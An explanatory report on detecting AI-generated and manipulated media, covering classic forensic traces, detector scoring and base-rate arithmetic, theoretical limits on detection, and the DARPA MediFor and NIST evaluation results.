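# What two decades of media forensics teach about detecting AI-generated evidence at scale

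## How media forensics works and how detectors are scored

Media forensics is the study of whether an image, video or sound recording is what its presenter says it is. Delp (2022), in *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics*, says the field asks whether somebody has manipulated a file, where in the file, and which tool or person did it. People manipulated media long before AI. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, reproduce a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant that somebody assembled from three Civil War photographs around 1902. They say generative AI has reduced the skill and money needed to make a convincing fake.

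"AI-generated evidence" is any file made wholly or partly by a generative AI model and offered as proof of an event, whether to a court, a newsroom, an insurer, an online platform or an intelligence analyst. Such images, video and audio are also called synthetic media. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person. Manipulated media are genuine recordings that have been edited, with or without AI. A generator is the AI model that produces a fake, and a detector is a program that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic or manipulated.

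Media forensics covers two different jobs, examining a single disputed file and screening files in bulk. An expert can spend days on a disputed file and may have access to the camera, the original recording and other photographs from the same device. The question is often narrow. For example, *Research links digital images, cameras* (Barker, 2006) reported that defendants in child abuse cases would often argue that the images had not come from their camera or did not show real children. In screening, a platform or agency runs a program over millions of files, spending only a moment on each and with no camera to compare. Metadata such as the date and camera model rarely help with screening because social networks routinely strip them, as *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) points out. DARPA's *MediFor*, a US defense research program that ran from 2016 to 2020, aimed to automate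 forensic assessment.

MediFor's researchers sorted the clues into three categories, which the rest of the field has largely adopted. Digital integrity is whether the file's pixels and compression carry marks that fit its supposed history. Physical integrity is whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. Semantic integrity is whether the content agrees with outside information, such as the weather that day. Most of the work has gone into digital integrity.

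### Traces in the pixels

A trace is a measurable mark that a camera, an editing step, a generator or a codec (a compression program) leaves in a file. Systematic work on traces dates from about 2003. *Statistical Tools for Digital Image Forensics* (Popescu, 2004), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hany Farid at Dartmouth College, describes tests for five kinds of trace: resized or rotated regions, disturbed color interpolation, repeated JPEG compression, duplicated regions and inconsistent noise. The tests work without a watermark (a signal hidden in a file when it is created), which mattered because most cameras at the time could not add one.

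Resizing shows the reasoning best. Suppose a forger pastes a person into a group photograph and enlarges the figure to match the others. The editing software has to invent pixels between the original ones. Farid, in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, works through the simplest case, in which the software doubles the length of a row of pixels x. Every odd pixel of the new row y is an original, y(2i−1) = x(i), and every even pixel is the average of two originals, y(2i) = 0.5x(i) + 0.5x(i+1). Substitute the first equation into the second and the old row drops out:

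y(2i) = 0.5y(2i−1) + 0.5y(2i+1)

An examiner who has only the enlarged row of pixels can check whether every second pixel is exactly the average of its neighbors, a pattern that would hardly ever appear in an untouched photograph.

In a real edit, the examiner knows neither the scaling factor nor which pixels the software created. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of resampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) handles both unknowns with an algorithm that estimates the probability that each pixel is a blend of its neighbors, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the weights of the blend, and repeats. A Fourier transform, which breaks the resulting map of probabilities into repeating patterns, shows sharp spikes for a resampled region. Laser Focus World's *Algorithm detects non-watermarked digital forgeries* (2004) illustrated this with a photograph of two stools from which the researchers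 had removed one. The spikes appeared for the altered region but not for an unaltered one. The spikes also indicate the amount of resizing, though some amounts can't be told apart (enlarging to 5/4 and shrinking to 3/4 leave the same pattern).

Cameras produce a similar regularity by themselves. Most have a single sensor behind a repeating grid of red, green and blue filters, so the camera measures one color at each pixel and computes the other two from nearby pixels. Pasted material usually disrupts this pattern, but a knowledgeable forger can restore it by reapplying the original filter grid to the finished image and interpolating the missing colors again.

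The other founding paper of the period tied a photograph to one particular camera. Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, exploited the fact that manufacturing leaves each sensor element slightly too sensitive to light or not sensitive enough, and that these errors stay put for years. Researchers call the pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Farid's survey models a recorded image as

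I = I₀ + γI₀K + N

where I₀ is the noise-free image, K the sensor's fixed pattern, γ a constant and N the remaining noise. To estimate K, an examiner takes a set of photographs from the camera (at least 50, as a general rule), runs a noise filter over each and subtracts the filtered version from the original. What remains is mostly noise. Averaging these residuals cancels the random part and leaves the pattern. The examiner then extracts the residual of the questioned photograph in the same way and measures its correlation with the pattern. A strong correlation ties the file to the camera, much as scratches tie a bullet to a gun, and a patch with no correlation inside an otherwise matching image suggests that somebody replaced that patch.

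PRNU, the noise pattern of a camera's sensor, was long the most trusted trace in the field, but phones have made it less reliable. Recent phones process their pixels heavily before saving, and phones of one model can leave the same artificial pattern on every picture, so a photograph can match a phone that did not take it. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) reported high false-alarm rates on recent devices, and *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) tied some false matches to diagonal patterns in Samsung Galaxy pictures. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. Scores for the right phone and the wrong phone overlapped substantially in every group, and for the iPhone 17 Pro Max the two distributions were nearly identical. Results improved when the researchers subtracted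 the average score that the same photograph receives against other phones with the same model and software. The device's own signal therefore seems to survive, but the correction depends on which comparison phones the examiner has.

JPEG compression also leaves traces. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. An edited photograph has typically gone through this twice, once in the camera and once when the forger saved the edited version. Suppose the first step size is 3, the second is 2, and results are rounded down. After the first save, the coefficients can only be multiples of 3, such as 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Dividing those by 2 gives 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the values 2, 5 and 8 never occur. A histogram of the coefficients therefore has regular gaps that a singly compressed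 image lacks.

Such gaps are weak evidence on their own because, as Farid notes, a person can save a photograph again after merely looking at it. An image with double-compression traces everywhere except in one area is much more suspicious, because that area has a different history from the rest. But the traces are easily lost. Verdoliva shows JPEG-based methods that correctly located a forgery but failed after the image was slightly recompressed or resized to 90%. Platforms and messaging apps recompress or resize nearly everything people share, which is known as re-encoding, so a method that works on the original file may be useless for screening.

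### Physics and meaning

Lighting is harder to fake with an ordinary photo editor. For a matte surface under one distant light, brightness at a point is I = N·L + A, where N is the direction the surface faces, L the direction of the light and A the ambient light. N is hard to measure from a photograph except along an object's outline, where the surface is side-on to the camera and N lies in the image plane. Three outline points that face different ways are enough to solve for A and the two components of L in that plane. An examiner can repeat this for each person in a group photograph. If the light falls on one person from the left and on another from the right, the picture is probably a composite. The method makes strong assumptions of one light and uniform material, and Farid describes extensions to several lights and to reflections in the eye.

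In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*, Matthew Turek, who led MediFor, gave the everyday example of a boat, which should leave a wake that fits its motion. AI generators make this type of mistake too. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) catalogs shadows that point in diverging directions or don't match any light source. Such mistakes may not last, since Verdoliva judged as early as 2020 that sophisticated manipulations were getting better at avoiding them.

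Semantic checks compare a file's content with outside information. MediFor researchers trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels of an outdoor photograph, and an analyst can compare such an estimate with weather records for the claimed place and date. A web search for near-identical copies may find the picture from which somebody took an object. *Semantic Forensics*, DARPA's page on MediFor's successor program, says such checks favor the defender, who needs to find only one or a few inconsistencies while the forger has to get every detail right. That is too optimistic for screening, because genuine photographs also contain odd things and arrive with wrong dates. But semantic checks can expose an untouched photograph with a false caption, which no pixel test can do.

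### From hand-built tests to trained classifiers

In most of the tests above, a researcher works out what some process does to an image and then builds a check for it. Farid told Laser Focus World in 2004 that experts could foil any one of his group's tools, but that using several together offered protection. In 2003 he and Siwei Lyu had already tried a different approach. They computed a set of general statistics from each image and trained a classifier on examples of both kinds, so that the computer learned to tell them apart. In the 2013 Image Forensics Challenge, run by the engineering society IEEE, the winning entries combined statistics of this family with other forensic tools and reached about 94% accuracy. Verdoliva also reports that accuracy fell when the training and test images came from unrelated collections, sometimes to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. Deep neural networks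 later learned from examples which features to measure, so researchers no longer had to choose the statistics themselves.

Wholly synthetic images have no camera traces because no lens or sensor produced them. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) used the PRNU method to test whether generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, leave traces of their own. They averaged the residuals of 512 images from one GAN and found a stable, nearly periodic pattern. New images from that GAN correlated with the pattern, while images from another GAN did not. The method identified the correct source among 20 GANs and two cameras 90.3% of the time, and 90.1% after very light JPEG compression.

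Part of the cause is upsampling, in which a generator enlarges a small internal grid into a full picture. This leaves periodic marks, much as resizing in a photo editor does. The marks differ by model. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) describes vertical stripes in the frequency spectrum of images from ProGAN, an early GAN, and bright spots in the spectrum of Stable Diffusion images. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) reports distinct peaks for every generator it covers.

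Many of these marks sit in the fine detail that resizing and compression remove. Some newer detectors, which put a simple classifier on top of a large, general-purpose vision model, hold up better. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) examines what these detectors respond to by partly dissolving real photographs into noise and having a diffusion model (the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion) rebuild them. The further this process went, the closer the detector's score moved to "fake", even though the picture showed the same scene, so the cue could not be the content. Swapping frequency bands between the real and rebuilt versions showed that the cue was mainly in coarse and medium-scale structure, which survives moderate compression.

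### Scoring a detector

A detector's score becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold. Take an invented detector and 20 invented files, ten genuine and ten fake:

| Files | Scores, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.34, 0.47, 0.97 |
| Fake | 0.41, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.85, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95 |

The detection rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine files that it wrongly flags. (The US standards institute NIST says "correct detection" and "false alarm".) Both depend on the threshold, and a threshold together with its two rates is an operating point:

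| Flag everything at or above | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 0% |

Researchers often prefer one number that covers all thresholds, usually the AUC ("area under the curve"). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine file. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The 20 files form 100 pairs of one fake and one genuine file, and the fake scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUC is 0.89.

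This detector has an AUC of 0.89, but it is useless to anyone who cannot accept false positives. One genuine file, perhaps a scan of an old print, scores 0.97, above every fake, so any threshold high enough to avoid that error also misses all ten fakes. A second detector also has an AUC of 0.89, but it catches 80% of the fakes with no false positives. One fake scores 0.03, below every genuine file, and another scores just under the highest genuine file, but the other eight score above all ten genuine files.

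The same thing happens at higher AUCs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genuine files score above every fake and the other 980 score below every fake. The AUC is 0.98. A false-positive rate of 1% allows ten genuine files to be flagged, and the ten highest-scoring files are all genuine, so the detector catches no fakes. At 2% it catches all of them. A detector that catches most fakes at 1% can have the same AUC, so the detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate is the more useful figure.

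Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes many genuine files. With only ten, the lowest nonzero rate a test can show is 10%, and a detector whose true rate is 10% has about a one-in-three chance of making no errors on them. Loison and colleagues had only 40 comparisons between a photograph and the wrong phone in some of their groups, so they reported results at a 5% false-positive rate, while stating that 5% is too high for operational forensic use.

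The acceptable operating point depends on the job. At a 1% false-positive rate, a platform that screens a million genuine uploads wrongly flags about 10,000 of them, and someone has to deal with each one. At the same rate, an examiner with a single disputed video has a 1% chance of a wrong flag if the video is genuine, and can spend a day examining its shadows, compression history and camera. In both cases, how much a flag should count also depends on how common fakes are among the files that reach the detector.

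## Base rates and theoretical limits on detection at scale

The base rate is the share of fakes among the files that a detector receives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines it with the detector's accuracy to give the chance that a flag is right. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999, and

odds of a fake after a flag = likelihood ratio × odds of a fake before the flag

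The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If a detector flags 40% of fakes and 4% of genuine files, a flag multiplies the odds that the file is fake by ten.

In a 2020 US government test, the Purdue-Polimi team's system caught 43.6% of manipulated images at a 5% false-positive rate, according to *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020). If a platform used a detector with those rates to screen 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1 in 1,000 was fake, it would correctly flag 436 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag 49,950 of the 999,000 genuine files. Only 0.9% of the flags would be right, so a moderator who opened every flagged file would see about 115 genuine files for each fake.

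Now suppose a court considers a single exhibit 50% likely to be fake and runs the same detector on it. The odds before the flag are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 43.6/5, or 8.7, so a flag raises the odds to 8.7 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% is of limited help if the detector then misses most fakes. In a November 2026 test of 18 video detectors, reported in *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues), the best detector at that rate, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of fakes.

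| | Purdue-Polimi | WaveRep |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 43.6% | 14.1% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Correct flags per day on the platform | 436 | 141 |
| Wrong flags per day on the platform | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Share of the platform's flags that are right | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Chance that a flagged exhibit is fake, if 50% before | 90% | 93% |

For half of the platform's flags to be right, its 436 correct flags can be matched by only 436 wrong ones among 999,000 genuine files, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Even a detector that caught every fake would need a rate of 0.1%, so as a rule of thumb the false-positive rate has to be below the base rate. A detector that makes no errors on n genuine files could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as 3/n. Confirming a rate of 0.04% therefore takes nearly 7,000 genuine files without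 one wrong flag, and Liu and colleagues' benchmark has about 3,000.

A file that passes gains little credibility either. The Purdue-Polimi detector passes 56.4% of fakes and 95% of genuine files, so a pass multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.59. The exhibit that started at 50% is still 37% likely to be fake after passing, or 46% with WaveRep. These figures also assume familiar generators, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a file with a negative result may have come from a generator the detector has not seen.

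### Using a likelihood ratio in court

The odds form lets the expert report only the likelihood ratio, which the judge or jury multiplies by the odds they held beforehand. The statistician Dennis Lindley laid out this approach in 1977, and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) restates it. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the chance of the evidence given innocence as the chance of innocence given the evidence. Here that would mean reading a 5% false-positive rate as a 5% chance that a flagged file is genuine. On the platform above, a flagged file has a 99.1% chance of being genuine.

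A detector's raw score must be calibrated before it can be read as a likelihood ratio, even if it runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a probability. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes this step, which uses a separate set of recordings of known origin to convert scores into likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1 favors neither hypothesis, and a ratio of 3 means the evidence supports one hypothesis three times as strongly as the other.

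Even a calibrated likelihood ratio holds only for files like those in the calibration set. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set several video detectors to a 5% false-positive rate on their own benchmarks, then ran them on other public collections of genuine video. Every detector flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one collection, and one detector flagged essentially every clip in a collection. If the Purdue-Polimi detector's false-positive rate rose to 15% and its detection rate stayed the same, its likelihood ratio would drop from 8.7 to 2.9, and the flagged exhibit would be 74% likely to be fake instead of 90%. An expert who quotes a benchmark's ratio for an old phone video or a scan from a newspaper archive is therefore also claiming that the file resembles those in the benchmark.

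### How common fakes are

For most platforms, nobody knows the base rate. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one in a million videos might be deepfakes. At one in a million, the platform above would receive one fake a day and wrongly flag about 50,000 videos. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) reports that a detector run on about 15 million Twitter profile pictures flagged 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as AI-generated. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would have flagged about as many if every picture had been genuine.

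Both estimates are old for this subject. Six companies that publish counts, including the makers of Kling and Grok Imagine, now together generate about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, or 17 million a day, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Many of these videos never reach a platform, but synthetic files presumably make up a much larger share of ordinary uploads than in 2020. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

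If one in four files were fake, about three-quarters of the Purdue-Polimi detector's flags would be correct. But most synthetic files are advertisements, jokes and illustrations, and correctly flagging an advertisement doesn't help an analyst looking for fraud. So as AI media become more common, a "synthetic" flag becomes more likely to be correct but less useful for finding fraud. The base rate that matters for misuse is the share of files that are both synthetic and deceptive, which may still be tiny.

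A detector too weak to judge single files can still estimate how common fakes are overall, because its errors can be subtracted:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The platform's detector flags 5.0386% of files, and (5.0386 − 5)/(43.6 − 5) correctly estimates that 0.1% are AI-generated. But if the true false-positive rate were 5.1% and the platform still assumed 5%, the detector would flag more files and the formula would give 0.36%, more than three times too high. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for detector errors with a more elaborate model of the same kind. This kind of correction is much more reliable when one file in four is AI-generated than when one in a thousand is.

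Checking fewer files is often the easiest way to make flags more trustworthy. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions and a defense that stops 90% of attacks but also 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of the interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defense's interventions are correct. That share falls to 8.3% at a base rate of 0.1% and to 0.9% at 0.01%, although the AUC stays the same. Checking only high-value decisions, such as large bank transfers, raises the base rate, and so the share of correct interventions, without any change to the detector. False alarms are also easier to resolve there, since a phone call to the customer settles them.

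### The total-variation bound

A better detector would improve all of these figures, but there is a mathematical limit on how good a detector can be. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit for text that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine output. Each possible text has some probability of being written by a person and some probability of being written by the model. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between these two probabilities. It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal for every text and 1 if people and the model never produce the same text.

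TV is also the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of texts that one could pick out. A detector at a given threshold picks out a set, namely the texts it flags. Machine text falls into that set at the detection rate and human text at the false-positive rate, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Drawing this ceiling for every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 and taking the area underneath gives the bound:

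AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and at a 1% false-positive rate it can catch at most 21% of the machine text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives the same limit as an error rate. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, any detector misclassifies at least ½(1 − TV) of them, or 40% here. Catching 90% of the machine text at a 1% false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

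A detector can still be useful when the total variation distance between generated and genuine files is only 0.2. Suppose a fifth of a generator's files carry a mark that no genuine file has, and the rest are indistinguishable from genuine files. A detector that looks for the mark would miss 80% of the fakes, but every file it flagged would be fake, however rare fakes are. The distance limits how many fakes a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate, but that rate can be zero.

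*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that at TV = 0, no detector can be more accurate than one that always guesses the more common class. On the platform, that guess is right 99.9% of the time but catches nothing, so accuracy is a poor measure for screening.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as language models improve. They computed it exactly for small models trained on artificial text, and estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups to make the estimate manageable. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original text. The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the true distances are at least as large as the estimates and may not have shrunk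 with them. Companies also tune commercial models to be helpful after the models have learned to imitate text, which is a different goal from writing like a typical person.

### Many samples from one source

The bound above is for a single sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has many, such as the posts from a Twitter account run by either a bot or a person. If the posts are independent draws from one source, the total variation distance between the bot and human distributions over sets of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number of posts needed for a given AUC is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post.

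In an invented example, a feature appears in 60% of a generator's files and 40% of genuine ones, so the total variation distance (TV) for this feature is 0.2. One file is weak evidence. With 101 independent files from one account, a detector that flags the account when the feature appears in more than half of them will catch about 98% of generator accounts and wrongly flag about 2% of genuine ones. With about 270 files, both error rates fall to 0.04%, the rate the platform needed. If the feature appears in 55% and 45% of files, TV is half as large and the detector needs four times as many files for the same error rates.

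In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the AUC of off-the-shelf text detectors rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so the paired training setup probably contributed too.

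### Images, video frames and accounts

The bound of Sadasivan and colleagues holds for any two distributions, so it applies unchanged to images, audio and video. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies it to images. The bound covers detectors that see only the file. A detector that also has a camera to compare against, a weather record or a signed record of origin can beat it. Re-encoding can never increase the total variation between genuine and fake files, because anyone who holds the original file could re-encode it before running a detector. Attackers who alter fakes to pass as genuine aim to reduce total variation further.

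The reply's assumption of independent samples is harder to carry over to images. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019) treats the pixels of one image as independent samples and concludes that the error shrinks exponentially with resolution. For a million pixels and a total variation distance of only 0.01 per pixel, its formula gives a share of missed fakes of at most e^−200, effectively zero. No real detector behaves like this, because neighboring pixels are nearly copies of each other. Agarwal and Varshney say they made the assumption to keep the test simple. In practice, higher resolution helps, but far less than the formula implies.

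Video frames have the same problem. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, but they come from a single run of the generator and mostly repeat one another. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples and shows that the number of samples needed for detection rises with the size of each dependent group and the strength of the dependence. A clip does add motion, which no single frame contains.

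The theory fits whole accounts best, because a detector can pool many files, but two things weaken the fit. First, an account may mix real and fake files. If only one in ten is fake, the total variation distance (TV) per file is a tenth as large, and the detector needs about a hundred times as many files. Second, an honest user's files tend to come from one phone and one editing app, so they share errors. If that phone sets off the detector once, it will probably do so every time, and pooling then increases confidence in the wrong verdict. Pooling also doesn't help with a one-off fake, such as a single cloned voice call or exhibit.

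### How close generators are to the limit

Nobody can measure total variation distance (TV) directly for photographs or video, because there are too many possible files. A detector's results do give a minimum, since TV is at least the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. D3, the detector with the highest AUC in Liu and colleagues' test, flagged 73.9% of the fake videos and 43.9% of the genuine ones at its default setting, so TV between those two sets of videos was at least about 0.30. No test gives a matching maximum, because eighteen weak detectors don't rule out a stronger one.

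For images, the evidence suggests that many detection failures come from training. Aczel and colleagues trained a diffusion generator on each of 19 image datasets, then trained detectors on its output. A fine-tuned standard network was nearly perfect on most datasets. It had the most trouble with the simplest ones, which the generator could learn almost exactly. The conditions were favorable: the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and were not re-encoded, and the detectors had trained on the same generator they were tested on. But *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports an average AUC of about 0.96 after both genuine and generated images had been re-posted three times, so re-posting doesn't always destroy the evidence.

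It is less clear why detection fails on video that has gone through several platforms. In Liu and colleagues' test, WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to near 0.5 within five re-encodes. Re-encoding had removed either nearly all the evidence or only the kind that WaveRep looks for. The natural test is to retrain a detector on re-encoded files, though a failure would not be conclusive, because a better detector might still succeed. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tried something similar with images, and training on processed files restored the lost trace only for the types of processing in the training set. That is a training failure, though it would be hard to fix if every platform processes files differently. Liu and colleagues suggest that detection from the file alone may have reached its limits, but their test can't establish that, because they ran all 18 detectors with their official settings and trained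 none of them on the benchmark's generators or re-encoding.

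## DARPA's MediFor program and the NIST evaluations, 2016 to 2020

MediFor provides the best record of how detectors performed on unfamiliar files before 2020. DARPA wanted a single platform that would detect manipulated images and video automatically, describe how they had been changed, and judge the overall integrity of each file. The agency complained that existing tools each covered only part of the problem and that none scaled well. Some teams built individual checks, and others built software to combine the results.

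NIST, the US standards institute, released a starter dataset in 2016 and then ran an evaluation every year from 2017 to 2020, according to its *Open Media Forensics Challenge*. The 2017 round was called the Nimble Challenge, and the later rounds were called the Media Forensics Challenge.

### Recorded edits and withheld answers

A fair test needs the right answer for every file, and in forensics nobody can reliably work out afterwards how a file was edited. MediFor's editors therefore recorded their steps as they worked. *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets* (Guan, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) describes this record, called a journal. In its example, an editor starts with a photograph straight from a camera, duplicates an umbrella in it and pastes in a polar bear from another picture. The journaling software saves the image after each step, along with the type of edit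 and a mask of the changed pixels.

Because every edit has its own mask, NIST could score a detector on one kind of edit at a time. One system tried to mark the altered areas of the polar bear picture. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.54 for all the edits together, 0.71 for the duplicated umbrella, and 0 for the bear, which it missed completely.

Editing by hand is slow, so the data teams also wrote software that added steps to human journals or generated whole journals. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 30% of the journals in the 2018 image test were human, 31% extended and 39% automatic. The best detector led on all three kinds, but some others did noticeably better on human edits and some on automatic ones, so a detector's score on automatic edits can be a poor guide to its performance on human ones.

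NIST kept the people who made the forgeries apart from the people who built the detectors. Detector teams could give advice, but they supplied no test files and did not help design the test. Otherwise a team could have filled the test, even unintentionally, with the kind of edit its own method handled best.

Each year's test had an open subset and sealed ones. For the open subset, NIST sent teams the files without the answers, and the teams ran their detectors on their own computers and returned the scores. For the sealed subsets, teams delivered their software in a container, packaged with everything it needed to run, and a contractor ran it on files the teams never received. The contractor tried this in 2018, and it became a regular part of the evaluation in 2019.

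Most of the published figures, including all those from 2018 below, come from the open subset, which gave teams some room to tune. One team entered 27 versions of its image detector in 2018, and Lee and colleagues counted the best. This probably mattered little for images, because with thousands of files in each class, luck moves an AUC by only about 0.01. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021*, also found that scores on the open subset were only slightly higher than scores on the sealed subsets of the same year.

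Withholding the answers mattered far more. One team's detector had an AUC of 0.81 on the 2019 images. After NIST released the answers, the team trained on them and reached an AUC of 0.99 on the same images.

### Six tasks

By 2020 NIST was testing systems on six tasks. In the first, the system receives a file with nothing to compare it with, as is usual in bulk screening. In the other five, it is given a camera, an event, a second image or a large collection.

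| Task | Question | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation detection and localization | Did somebody edit this file, and where? | See the following sections |
| Splice detection | Does this image contain part of that one? | AUC 0.77 (2018) |
| Camera verification | Did this camera take the picture? | AUC 0.87 (2018 and 2020) |
| Event verification | Does the picture come from this event? | AUC 0.91 (2020) |
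| Provenance filtering | Which images in a huge collection are related to this one? | 90% of related images among the first 300 results (2018) |
| Provenance graph building | Which of the related images came from which? | Overlap with the true graph of 0.57 out of 1 (2018) |

The provenance result is impressive because the collection held about a million images. An analyst who can retrieve the original photograph hardly needs a detector, but the method fails when the original is not in the collection.

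In camera verification, the best 2020 system identified 67% of true matches across 106 cameras at a 5% false-positive rate. Video was much harder, and the only team to enter had a system with an AUC of 0.69 that produced results for just 17% of the videos.

### Image results

Seventeen teams entered the 2018 image test, which had 3,265 manipulated and 14,156 untouched images. The best detector had an AUC of 0.83 and caught 47% of the manipulated images at a 5% false-positive rate. The runner-up had an AUC of 0.75 and caught 28%. The median team had an AUC of 0.61 and caught 7%, compared with 5% for flagging images at random.

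Localization, the marking of the altered area, went worse. NIST scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the pixels that a system marks with the pixels that the editor changed:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of altered pixels that the system marked, FN the altered pixels it missed, FP the unaltered pixels it marked and TN the unaltered pixels it left alone. The best MCC in 2018 was 0.26, which is weak. Suppose an editor changed 10 of the 100 squares in an image. A system that marks 20 squares, including 5 of the altered ones, has an MCC of (5 × 75 − 15 × 5)/1,200, or 0.25. It has missed half of the edit, and three-quarters of the squares it marked were unaltered. NIST's scoring also favored the systems, because it chose the best threshold for each image after comparing the system's output with the correct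 answer, which an examiner can't do.

The system that localized manipulations best ranked third in detection, while the detection winner had a localization MCC of 0.15. A system can be fairly good at detecting that an image has been manipulated without being able to show where, which limits its value to anyone who has to explain a finding.

The 2020 test had about 20,000 images, and 12 teams entered 82 detectors. The best AUC was 0.81. Purdue-Polimi's system, used in the base-rate calculations above, matched that AUC to two decimals and caught 43.6% of the manipulated images at a 5% false-positive rate. The best MCC was 0.247, from a system with a March 2019 date in its identifier.

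Fiscus and colleagues also ranked 24 kinds of edit by how easily the 2020 systems detected them. Changes to exposure and hue were the easiest to detect, and the hardest were painted shadows, cropping and splices, in which an editor pastes in part of another photograph. This order matters because a splice can show a person in a place they never visited, while brightening a photograph rarely misleads people. Images with six or more edits were also easier to detect than images with one, so a forger who made a single careful splice had a better chance of escaping detection than these averages suggest.

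AI-filled regions were easier to detect than most of the 24 edits ranked, but they were the hardest to localize.

### From 0.99 in validation to 0.81 on the test

Mayachitra, a company in Santa Barbara, California, had the highest image AUC in 2020. *Holistic Image Manipulation Detection using Pixel Cooccurrence Matrices* (Nataraj, Goebel and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. For each color channel, the program counts how often a pixel of value i has a neighbor of value j, once for horizontal neighbors and once for vertical ones. There are 256 possible values, so each count fills a 256-by-256 table, whatever the image's size. A standard neural network then learns to distinguish the tables of edited images from those of unedited ones. The idea is that almost any edit disturbs the usual relations between neighboring pixels.

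The researchers pooled 59,774 images that NIST had released for development, trained on 90% of them and kept 10% for validation. The AUC on the validation images was above 0.99. On the 2020 test, a model trained on the same development images had an AUC of 0.77. Adding about 37,000 images from earlier years' tests to the training data raised it to 0.81.

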